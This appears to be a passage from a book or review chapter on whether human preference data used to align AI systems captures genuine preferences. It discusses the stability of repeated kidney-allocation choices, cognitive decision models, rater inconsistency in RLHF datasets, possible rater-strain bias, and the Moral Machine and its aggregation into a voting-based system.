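Freedman and colleagues' participants judged each pair once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would give the same answer again. The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and asked them to complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their characteristics so that participants would be less likely to notice the repeats. They analysed the answers of participants who had given at least 300, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

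Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years, had one elderly dependent, would be able to work 20 hours a week and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years of life, had waited 3 years, had no elderly dependents, would be able to work 40 hours a week and was obese.

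Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable, and the minimum is 50%. In the second study, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the controversial ones. Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In the first study, only one pair divided people as much as the researchers had intended, and stability on it was 89.7%.

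| Controversial pair, second study | How the group split | Average stability | Mean time for a person's usual answer | Mean time for a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63–37 | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second (described above) | 53–47 | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Third | 72–28 | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

On the second pair, the group was almost evenly divided, but most individuals leaned clearly toward one patient or the other. A model fitted to the pooled answers would not show these individual preferences.

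Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals, because people took longer over them than over their usual answers. Participants also had to confirm each choice before it took effect, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients wasn't a good explanation either. The patients in all three controversial pairs differed in all five characteristics, but so did those in one of the easy pairs, where people's answers were 99% stable.

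How close a choice is explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, which weighted each characteristic, and used the weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. On the controversial pairs, people answered more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Some of this correlation is built in, because a fifth of the answers behind the scores came from the repeated pairs themselves, and inconsistent answers to a pair bring its two scores closer together. Still, the result is what one would expect if hard choices are unstable because they are close. This is awkward for preference learning, since close pairs are also the most informative about how a person trades one characteristic against another.

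The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people.

Much of that disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. When Boerstler and colleagues ran the same analysis on an imaginary participant who followed a fixed list of rules without error, the session models agreed 88.6% of the time. They took the gap between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But random errors may explain some or all of the gap, because they would lower agreement even for a person whose scores never changed. The comparison can't separate such errors from real changes in how people decide.

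### When a reversal is ordinary noise

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will sometimes reverse their choices even if their preferences are fixed. When a person's scores for two patients differ by about 1.8 to 2, the model predicts that they will pick the lower-scoring patient 12–14% of the time.

Random reversals do little harm to an estimate built on hundreds of answers because they average out, but they can't average out in a decision based on one answer. Suppose a hospital asks a person with a 14% reversal rate to choose between two patients and acts on the answer. There is a 14% chance that the kidney goes to the patient this person would usually turn down. If the hospital asks on two different days, there is a 24% chance that the answers contradict each other (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Taking the majority of three answers would cut the 14% to about 5%, and the majority of five would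 cut it to about 2%, if the errors are independent.

Averaging a person's answers helps only if their reversals are errors, and the stability figures can't show whether they are. Someone who chose one patient in the first five sessions, then reconsidered and chose the other in the last five, would have a stability of 50%, and the average of their answers would describe a view they never held. Someone who answered at random, perhaps because they were indifferent, would have an average stability of 59% over 20 answers. Boerstler and colleagues note that an indifferent person can have a perfectly consistent strategy and still give varying answers, but that the result still matters to the patients.

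Participants had no way to say that two patients were equal. People sometimes choose a coin flip when it is offered, unlike most of the language models tested in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025). But the forced choice doesn't explain every preference in these surveys. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) used scenarios in which one patient's behaviour, such as drinking or smoking, may have contributed to the illness. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient even though they could have left the decision to chance, as the language models in that study usually did.

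### What people said while they chose

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* to find out how people reach these decisions. Each participant talked through three pairs of patients. Two were pairs that Boerstler and colleagues' participants had found hard to answer consistently, and the interviewees split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

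Some participants kept a tally. One participant gave a patient three points (for dependents, years of life and normal weight) and the other patient two (for working hours and time on the waiting list), then said that dependents and years of life should weigh more. A linear score describes this kind of reasoning fairly well.

Other participants decided by a single characteristic. In one comparison, the first patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while the second had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant called the choice really difficult and chose the patient who would gain more years. Another thought the advantages on each side cancelled out, and chose the patient with a dependent because that patient had waited longer.

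Half of the participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules for a characteristic. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because whether one child or two lost a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". The same participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. For some participants, the importance of one characteristic also depended on another. Two of them said that dependents should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough that the dependents probably were too.

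Four participants wanted more information about the patients before deciding, and said that it might change their answer. People can't ask for more information in a survey, so they have to guess. If they guess differently on different days, they may choose differently even though they want the same thing. The guess then becomes part of the hidden context.

Four participants changed their minds about what mattered while explaining themselves. One first said that working hours were irrelevant, then treated them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". This participant may have discovered a reason they had held all along, or may have formed the preference on the spot. The later view is closer to a reflective preference, since more thought went into it. But having to give an interviewer reasons could also push people towards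 whatever view is easiest to defend.

Interviews also have limits as evidence, because people may not know how they decide. Many of these participants mixed up how they had chosen with the policy they would recommend. Most said that adding up weighted characteristics came closest to what they did, but nobody could give precise weights.

### Simplify each characteristic, then compare

If people choose in these ways, a model could include the shortcuts. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) try this with a two-stage model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. The first stage applies a separate simplifying rule to each characteristic. The rule might ignore the characteristic, turn it into a yes or no, or, if it is measured in years, make each extra year count for less than the one before. The second stage combines the simplified values and compares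 the patients.

Cousins and colleagues derive the model from axioms, which are conditions they think an ideal process of choosing between two options should meet. In plain terms:

1. The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
2. The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C.
3. Every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair. (This is a technical condition.)
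4. The effect of changing two characteristics at once follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

Together these imply that the choice has the following form, where a₁ and b₁ are the patients' values on the first characteristic and h₁ is the simplifying rule for it:

P(A over B) = σ( [h₁(a₁) + h₂(a₂) + …] − [h₁(b₁) + h₂(b₂) + …] )

Here σ can be any suitable S-shaped curve, and choosing the logistic function gives a Bradley–Terry model. If each rule multiplies its characteristic by a constant, the score is the usual linear one. A weaker version of the fourth axiom lets the rule for one characteristic depend on the value of another, as it did for the people who cared about dependents only when they were young.

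Suppose a judge gives a patient 1 point for every year of life gained and 8 points for having dependents, no matter how many. An analyst instead assumes that her score is linear, with 1 point per year and 4 points per dependent. So far, the judge has only seen patients with no dependents or with two.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Judge's threshold rule | Analyst's linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
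| Observed | 2 dependents, 10 years | none, 15 years | 18 to 15: A | 18 to 15: A |
| Observed | 2 dependents, 10 years | none, 20 years | 18 to 20: B | 18 to 20: B |
| Observed | 2 dependents, 9 years | 2 dependents, 12 years | 17 to 20: B | 17 to 20: B |
| New | 1 dependent, 14 years | 2 dependents, 12 years | 22 to 20: A | 18 to 20: B |

The two rules give every observed patient the same number of points, so no number of comparisons like these could distinguish them. If the points are Bradley–Terry scores, the judge will choose patient A in the new pair 88% of the time, but the analyst predicts 12%. Showing her some patients with one dependent would reveal the difference. The 2020 survey has the same problem, because its patients were all either 30 or 70, and a threshold at any age in between would fit the answers as well as a steady decline.

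Cousins and colleagues tested their model on 15 people from Boerstler and colleagues' first study and 40 from the second. They also built five simulated choosers that followed rules taken from the interviews. For each person or simulated chooser, they fitted the models to 70% of the answers and predicted the rest.

| Share of held-out choices predicted correctly | First study | Second study | Simulated choosers |
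|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model, fitted to probabilities | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Two-stage model, fitted to right-or-wrong predictions | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Linear score (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model is clearly more accurate than the linear score on the simulated choosers, which the researchers built to use shortcuts. On real people, the two are almost equally accurate. This doesn't show that people add up linear scores, since two different rules can agree on most pairs, and people sometimes reverse their own choices, which probably leaves little room for improvement. But the accuracy figures also provide little evidence that people use shortcuts. Most of the evidence for that comes from the interviews.

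The two-stage model does give a more detailed picture. For one participant in the first study, it showed that going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and that years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. The linear score captured neither pattern, but it predicted 76% of this participant's choices correctly, compared with 78% for the two-stage model.

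Some shortcuts that people reported don't fit the new model. Suppose someone ignores a two-year difference in waiting time, as the participant in the interviews did, but counts a four-year difference. A patient who has waited one year then ties with a patient who has waited three, and the patient who has waited three ties with one who has waited five, but the five-year patient beats the one-year patient. No rule that gives each waiting time its own value can reproduce this. The first three axioms also rule out circular preferences.

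### Shortcuts people would keep, and shortcuts they would drop

A model may capture how someone chooses but not what they want. The participant who considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, had a moral reason for it, so an allocation system that counted each child separately would get that person's values wrong. The participant who went with the years of life did so "in a spot of indecisiveness", and may have used that rule just to get through a hard question. Both rules would appear in the fitted model in the same way, as a characteristic with a certain shape and weight, so a researcher could not tell from the choices alone which rule reflected a conviction.

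Three of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried that their own choices were biased, for instance that being a parent made them favour patients with children. They hoped an AI system could be more objective, but one that copied their choices faithfully would also copy any such bias.

Cousins and colleagues ask whether a model like theirs matches the process people actually use or an idealised version of it, and say that each has its virtues. In a 2025 version of the paper, they say that a system should not imitate the shortcuts people take because they are tired or because of how a question is framed. They suggest using the fitted model to find these shortcuts, then replacing them with rules that the person specifies.

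The two-stage model would suit this use because a person can read a rule such as "any dependents count the same" and say whether they agree, which is much harder with a random forest. The comparisons would then supply a draft of the person's view, and the person's verdict on that draft would determine what the system does. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the fitted rules well enough to correct them.

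## Raters who give the same item different scores

In the repeated kidney choices, most people leaned clearly towards one patient even when the pair was hard. Much of the feedback used to train chatbots concerns smaller matters, such as how good a reply to "Hello" is, and raters may have no view on these until they are asked. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have worked hard on how to combine raters' answers but have rarely asked whether the answers are preferences at all. They draw on about sixty years of research in psychology and political science to question the first assumption behind a fitted score, which is that raters have a preference before they are asked.

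### Answers without opinions

The same Americans answered the same policy questions in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many changed sides from one interview to the next. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse suggested that some respondents held fixed opinions and the rest answered more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. If he was right, people who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 had no fixed opinion, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. This held closely for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business.

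Suppose 1,000 people choose between A and B. Of these, 400 have a firm view (300 for A and 100 for B) and 600 toss a coin, so A wins by about 600 to 400. If everyone answers again, about 300 of the coin-tossers will repeat their first answer by chance. About 700 people will then appear consistent, including about 300 who have no opinion.

In the Bradley–Terry model, A's 60% share corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. Among the people with a view, A wins 75% of the time, a gap of about 1.1. Coin-tossing shrinks the gaps by pulling every pair towards 50–50, and an analyst who knew how common it was could undo the shrinkage. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in the robot experiments when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random answers mostly waste data, and they should distort the ranking only if people toss coins more often on some pairs than on others.

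### Preferences put together while answering

People can also answer sincerely without having had a view beforehand. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people can choose one gamble over another, then bid more for the one they turned down. This pattern, called a preference reversal, need not involve wavering, since the person might make the same choice and the same bids next week. An analyst's conclusion about which gamble the person wants more would depend on whether the analyst had collected only choices or only bids.

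The wording of a question can also change people's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of 10% mortality, although the information is identical. Psychologists call this a framing effect. In a 1995 article, Slovic argued that people construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have.

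A rater whose answers never change can still give answers that don't fit a model with one score per option. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported circular choices in 1969, and a sensible-looking rule can produce them. Suppose a tenant takes the cheaper of two flats unless the commutes differ by more than ten minutes, when she takes the shorter commute. Flat A costs £900 a month with a 20-minute commute, flat B costs £850 with 30 minutes, and flat C costs £800 with 40 minutes. She picks B over A and C over B to save money, then A over C to save 20 minutes. She could explain each answer and would give the same three every time, so repeating the questions would never reveal the problem.

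### Two sets of ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of these effects in two public datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people with roots in 75 countries talked to 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, participants saw up to four responses from different models and placed each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

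Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms, which contain ratings rather than pairwise choices, because more popular preference datasets rarely show one rater the same item twice. They searched for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a conflict when the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

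These counts overstate the inconsistency. The PRISM search matched prompts, and only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs also had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, and raters may simply have liked one better. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt more harmful. By their coding, 106 of the 240 conflicts came from raters who gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as a careful rater should.

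The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which a rater scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a greeting and an offer of help. In another case, a rater gave both 15 and 89 to the same accurate answer about the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt.

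A rater could give the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 without changing how they rank greetings, even though the scores seem hard to square with a stable opinion of it. The slider had no numbers, and the response usually appeared next to others. A plain greeting might look excellent beside three clumsy ones and poor beside three charming ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one person's slider scores are noisy. Pairwise choices might be steadier, or they might be unsteady in different ways, and the two datasets can't show which.

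### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories, each with a typical sign and a suggested treatment.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | Very different answers to the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | A view put together from whatever stands out | Different answers to the same content in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
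| Measurement artifact | A slip or a misunderstanding of the task | Illogical scores, or answers that depend on presentation order | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Similar answers across times, wordings and related items | Use it for training |

A designer can test a rater's consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, or comparing the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. These tests miss a common problem, which is that raters can each be consistent but interpret the same word differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass every test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

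The researchers classified 25 of the 44 PRISM cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a rater gave both 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive, and would have reason to score it differently in each case. In one of the artifacts, the chatbot repeated the user's question, and the rater scored it 1 one time and 47 another, perhaps without reading it.

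The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The sorting also depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. In all 44 cases, a rater gave the same item dissimilar scores, and the researchers told non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by whether they could think of a reason to care about the content. They classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but their criteria nearly guarantee that result.

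All 25 non-attitudes involved small talk or a factual question. Ghafouri and colleagues classified three of the four conflicts over ethical or political content as constructed preferences and one as genuine. They stress that these failures are common in judgments about values, which matter most for AI alignment. In their data, though, the preferences that seem to be missing altogether concern matters where few people would mind a chatbot making a small mistake. The ratings on values were unstable but probably still reflected some preference.

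### The same request in different words

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers used it to study wording. They treated three of the seven pairs as equivalent, which gave 281 pairs of scores. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these score pairs and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

| Subject of the two prompts | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
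|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Taking apart an app's code to find security flaws | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Large differences were about equally common on the app and reactor prompts. On the app prompts, raters moved in both directions, so the average barely changed. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points. Adding raters would average out the differences on the app prompts, but would only give a more precise estimate of the drop on the reactor prompts.

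A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and those decisions are open to dispute. The researcher treated the two app prompts as equivalent, although one asks how to find weaknesses "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". In a pair about self-injury, however, the researcher counted a similar statement of harmless intent as a real difference.

The two reactor prompts seem to be much the same request. One mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", and one rater scored them 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference. It could equally be a gap in knowledge, since few raters know how reactors work and the word "alarms" is easier to understand than the rest. The rater may have a firm, lasting wish that chatbots not help anyone sabotage a reactor, but fail to recognise that the second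 prompt asks for such help. Her volition would then be stable despite her inconsistent scores, much like Fred's wish for the diamond.

### Leaving out the inconsistent raters

The paper claims that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. According to an appendix, the researchers split the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five raters at a time, and took the majority view on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these changes as a share of the 150 prompts. Removing the less consistent raters accounts for only the 17 changes, or about 11%.

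Li and colleagues had also chosen the prompts to be contentious. They aimed for 64% of them to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift in the average can easily change a majority.

The study's method for identifying inconsistent raters has a more basic problem. No prompt appears twice, so the study compares how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts that the same person scored. Suppose five prompts on a theme range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who gives all five a 90 counts as perfectly consistent, while a more careful rater who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may count as inconsistent.

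This casts doubt on another finding, that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. The explanation may instead be that strict raters tend to score everything on an alarming theme as harmful, while permissive raters distinguish between the prompts. The study also does not show whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a trained model.

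### Whether a better noise model is enough

Many statisticians would accept that raters are inconsistent but deny that this requires a new theory. Their models can already include a separate error rate for each rater, a noise level for each item, and terms for wording and order. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers models for people who can't tell close options apart and for people with several conflicting utilities. These statisticians would say that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a model can learn like any other preference.

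Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference. They object to placing every kind of inconsistency on one noise scale, because answers that reflect no underlying view should be excluded, while answers that depend on wording carry information about what the rater weighs. They add that ordinary noise models deal poorly with errors that lean in one direction, such as those of the permissive raters.

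The reactor prompts illustrate the point better than that example, which is weak for the reasons above. A model with a term for wording could estimate that the first version adds 15 points to the average score. Someone would still have to decide whether to subtract them, because the ratings fit two explanations equally well. The mention of alarms may have helped raters notice a real danger, in which case the higher score is closer to what they want, or it may only have sounded frightening, in which case the lower score is closer.

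A model that includes each rater's error rate also needs repeated items, because nobody can estimate that rate from items the rater saw only once. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that this would add 5–10% to the cost of annotation, which seems worthwhile to find out whether the answers are reliable.

### Steady wants behind shifting choices

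Some inconsistency follows a pattern that a model of human judgment can predict. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a choice of trips. Given Paris or London, both with free coffee, 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London. When the organiser adds London without coffee as a third option, 40% choose London with coffee. Hardly anyone wants the new option, but adding it makes the better London trip more popular. Luce's choice axiom rules this out because it keeps the odds of Paris against London with coffee at 7 to 3, so the share choosing London with coffee could fall below 30% but not rise above it.

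Some researchers have taken such context effects as proof that people have no stable preferences. De Peuter and colleagues instead build on a model that assumes each option has a fixed utility, which people perceive only roughly. In this model, people also notice, with occasional mistakes, which option is better on each feature, and they combine both kinds of evidence to estimate each option's utility. Seeing that one London trip clearly beats another is mild evidence that it's a good trip, so people's estimate of it goes up although their tastes haven't changed.

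Exact calculations with this model are too slow for preference learning, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. They tested the approximation on four sets of human choices. In one, people had said which of two voting districts looked more compact, and small groups had separately ranked several sets of districts. The table shows how well each model predicted new choices and how closely its fitted utilities matched those rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

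| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Agreement with separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Bradley–Terry with weights that depend on the options shown | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Human-like model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Human-like model with weights that depend on the options shown | 3,276 | 0.53 |

The human-like model predicted choices only slightly better than plain Bradley–Terry, but its utilities matched the rankings far more closely. Bradley–Terry with adjustable weights predicted choices better than the basic human-like model but matched the rankings much less closely. A developer who picked a model by its predictions alone could therefore get a worse account of what people think.

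The separate rankings make this test useful because they provide evidence about people's views that the pairwise choices do not. But they cover only six sets of districts, and compactness is something people perceive rather than something they want. The model also requires every question to have the same number of options. De Peuter and colleagues have not applied it to chatbot responses, where they would have to model how people read and interpret the text.

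### Biases that raters share

Averaging across raters works best on individual inconsistency when different people's errors are unrelated. Raters who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same upsetting material may come to err in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for this. They suspect that people under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Nora picked thrillers partly because she was tired, and a tired or distressed rater's choices might similarly reflect their working day as well as the quality of the responses.

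Suppose strain affects 20% of comparisons and raises the chance of choosing the more comforting response by 15 percentage points in those comparisons. The overall chance then rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15). If the two responses would otherwise split evenly, the more comforting one now wins 53% of the time, a Bradley–Terry advantage of about 0.12. This gap is small, but it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and training a chatbot to score highly on the reward model can magnify it.

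Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the size of the 3-point shift harder to estimate, but it doesn't cause the shift, which would remain even if each rater were strained independently.

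Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. If the same strained raters made those comparisons, a model that has learned their bias will pass the test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore look for other evidence. They predict that the more distressing content raters see, the more they will prefer validating responses, and that chatbots will show the effect mainly in conversations about grief, loneliness or crisis. They also expect affected chatbots to offer more comfort before suggesting practical help, and to give fewer formulaic refusals when someone mentions suicide.

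This hypothesis has not yet been tested. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mostly from people who moderate or label harmful content, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot responses. Testing the link with exposure would require rater records that companies keep private. The planned pilot study would instead measure the style of the open model Tulu 3 at three successive stages of training. It could show whether the proposed measures of comforting language work, but not whether strained raters caused that language, because GPT-4o provided the preference ratings for the model's newly generated comparisons.

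## The Moral Machine and the option it left out

People can answer carefully and consistently and still give a misleading picture of what they want if the answer they would have chosen isn't offered. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody is bound to die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. On the whole, these favoured the young over the old, women over men and executives over homeless people. In 2020, two psychologists asked similar questions but let people answer that a car should treat everyone equally, and this was the most common answer to nearly every question.

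### Thirteen accidents

In every dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

The software fills each group with one to five characters from a set of 20, including a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of six comparisons: men against women, young against old, fit against less fit, higher status against lower status, humans against pets, and a larger group against a smaller one. The remaining dilemma is entirely random. The software also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside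 the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine dimensions and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

The Moral Machine had so many dilemmas that hardly any visitor would see the same one twice, so its data can't show how stable a visitor's choices were. The kidney studies could measure stability only because the researchers repeated pairs. The Moral Machine sample was also limited to people who happened to visit the site. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what a society prefers.

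### How conjoint analysis separates the dimensions

A visitor who saves two girls crossing legally and lets an old man who is jaywalking die may care about age, sex, numbers or the law. Conjoint analysis is a survey method for telling such influences apart. Researchers vary several features at random, so that the other features balance out over many dilemmas, and then calculate the effect of one feature at a time:

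weight = share of groups spared with the feature − share of groups spared with its opposite

For example, suppose visitors judge 2,000 dilemmas that each set a younger group against an older one.

| If the car stays on course | Dilemmas | Visitors save the young | Visitors save the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old die | 1,000 | 775 | 225 |
| The young die | 1,000 | 715 | 285 |

Visitors save the young in 1,490 of the 2,000 dilemmas (74.5%) and the old in 25.5%, so the weight of being young is 0.49. They let the car stay on course in 775 + 285 = 1,060 dilemmas (53%) and make it swerve in 47%, so the weight of staying on course is 0.06. The counts are invented, but they reproduce the two weights Awad and colleagues published. The strongest preferences in the real data were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

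This calculation doesn't assume Bradley–Terry or any other model of how people make errors. But like the fitted scores for Nora's books, the weights depend on which pairs the designers chose to show. In the published analysis, a younger group always faced an older one. If half the dilemmas had set young against young or old against old, each group in those dilemmas would have survived half the time on average. The young would then have survived 62.25% of the time overall and the old 37.75%, giving a weight of about 0.25, even though nobody's opinion about age had changed. The researchers later added a few such dilemmas but left them out of the main results. They expected five of the nine weights to halve if these dilemmas were equally represented.

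Conjoint analysis also requires randomisation, and *ConjointNet* (2025) points out that the Moral Machine's design was not fully random. Passengers can't jaywalk, for instance, so a simple comparison of passengers with pedestrians would mix in the effect of breaking the law. Awad and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the two only in dilemmas without crossing signals.

A weight is an average, so very different groups of people can produce the same one. Age would get its published weight of 0.49 if every visitor saved the young 74.5% of the time. It would also get this weight if 49% of visitors always saved the young and the other 51% ignored age, because 49% plus half of 51% is also 74.5%.

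### A car that consults a million models

The Moral Machine's main purpose was to study people's opinions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the data to build a system that could make the decisions itself, in four steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The researchers had 18,254,285 from 1,303,778 people.
2. Fit a separate model to each person's choices. The researchers used Thurstone's model and made each outcome's score a weighted sum of 23 features, such as how many doctors it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
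3. Average everyone's weights to get a single model.
4. When a new dilemma arises, score each outcome with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

The models are averaged because a car in an emergency has no time to compute a vote among 1.3 million of them. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, when the averaged model represents the voters, the highest-scoring outcome is a winner under a wide range of voting rules, including the Borda count. To check how much the averaging loses, they compared the averaged model's choices with a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% of the time with ten.

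These figures measure the quality of the summary, not whether the individual models are right. The researchers could not test the system against the decisions the 1.3 million people would reach together, because nobody knows those decisions. Each person had also supplied only about 14 comparisons, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter picked the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time, and 92.4% of the time with 100 comparisons per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues believe much of the noise in individual models cancels out in the average.

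They intend the system only for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. They also ask whether a car should take gender and profession into account when deciding who lives, but their voters had no way to answer that question. Suppose nine out of ten voters think gender should play no part, and their choices give it a weight of 0. The tenth would rather save women, and gives being female a weight of 0.5. The average is 0.05, so whenever a man and a woman are otherwise alike, the car kills the man. The model treats "gender must not count" the same as "I don't mind", so the tenth voter alone decides these cases.

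### Letting people answer "equally"

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine found a preference for unequal treatment largely because every available answer was unequal. They tested this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble the two populations. They asked about one feature at a time instead of showing accidents. For gender, one group had to say whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

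In the group with two options, 87.7% would save women, but in the group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% chose it. A smaller majority, 77.3%, chose to treat young and old equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every one of the eight features in the survey except the number of lives, where the most common answer was to save more people.

The 87.7% is compatible with the weak weight that saving women had in the Moral Machine. When a question mentions only gender, even a very slight leaning decides the answer, so a large majority need not mean a strong preference. The Moral Machine's scenarios also included other features, such as whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and a slight leaning on gender then made little difference.

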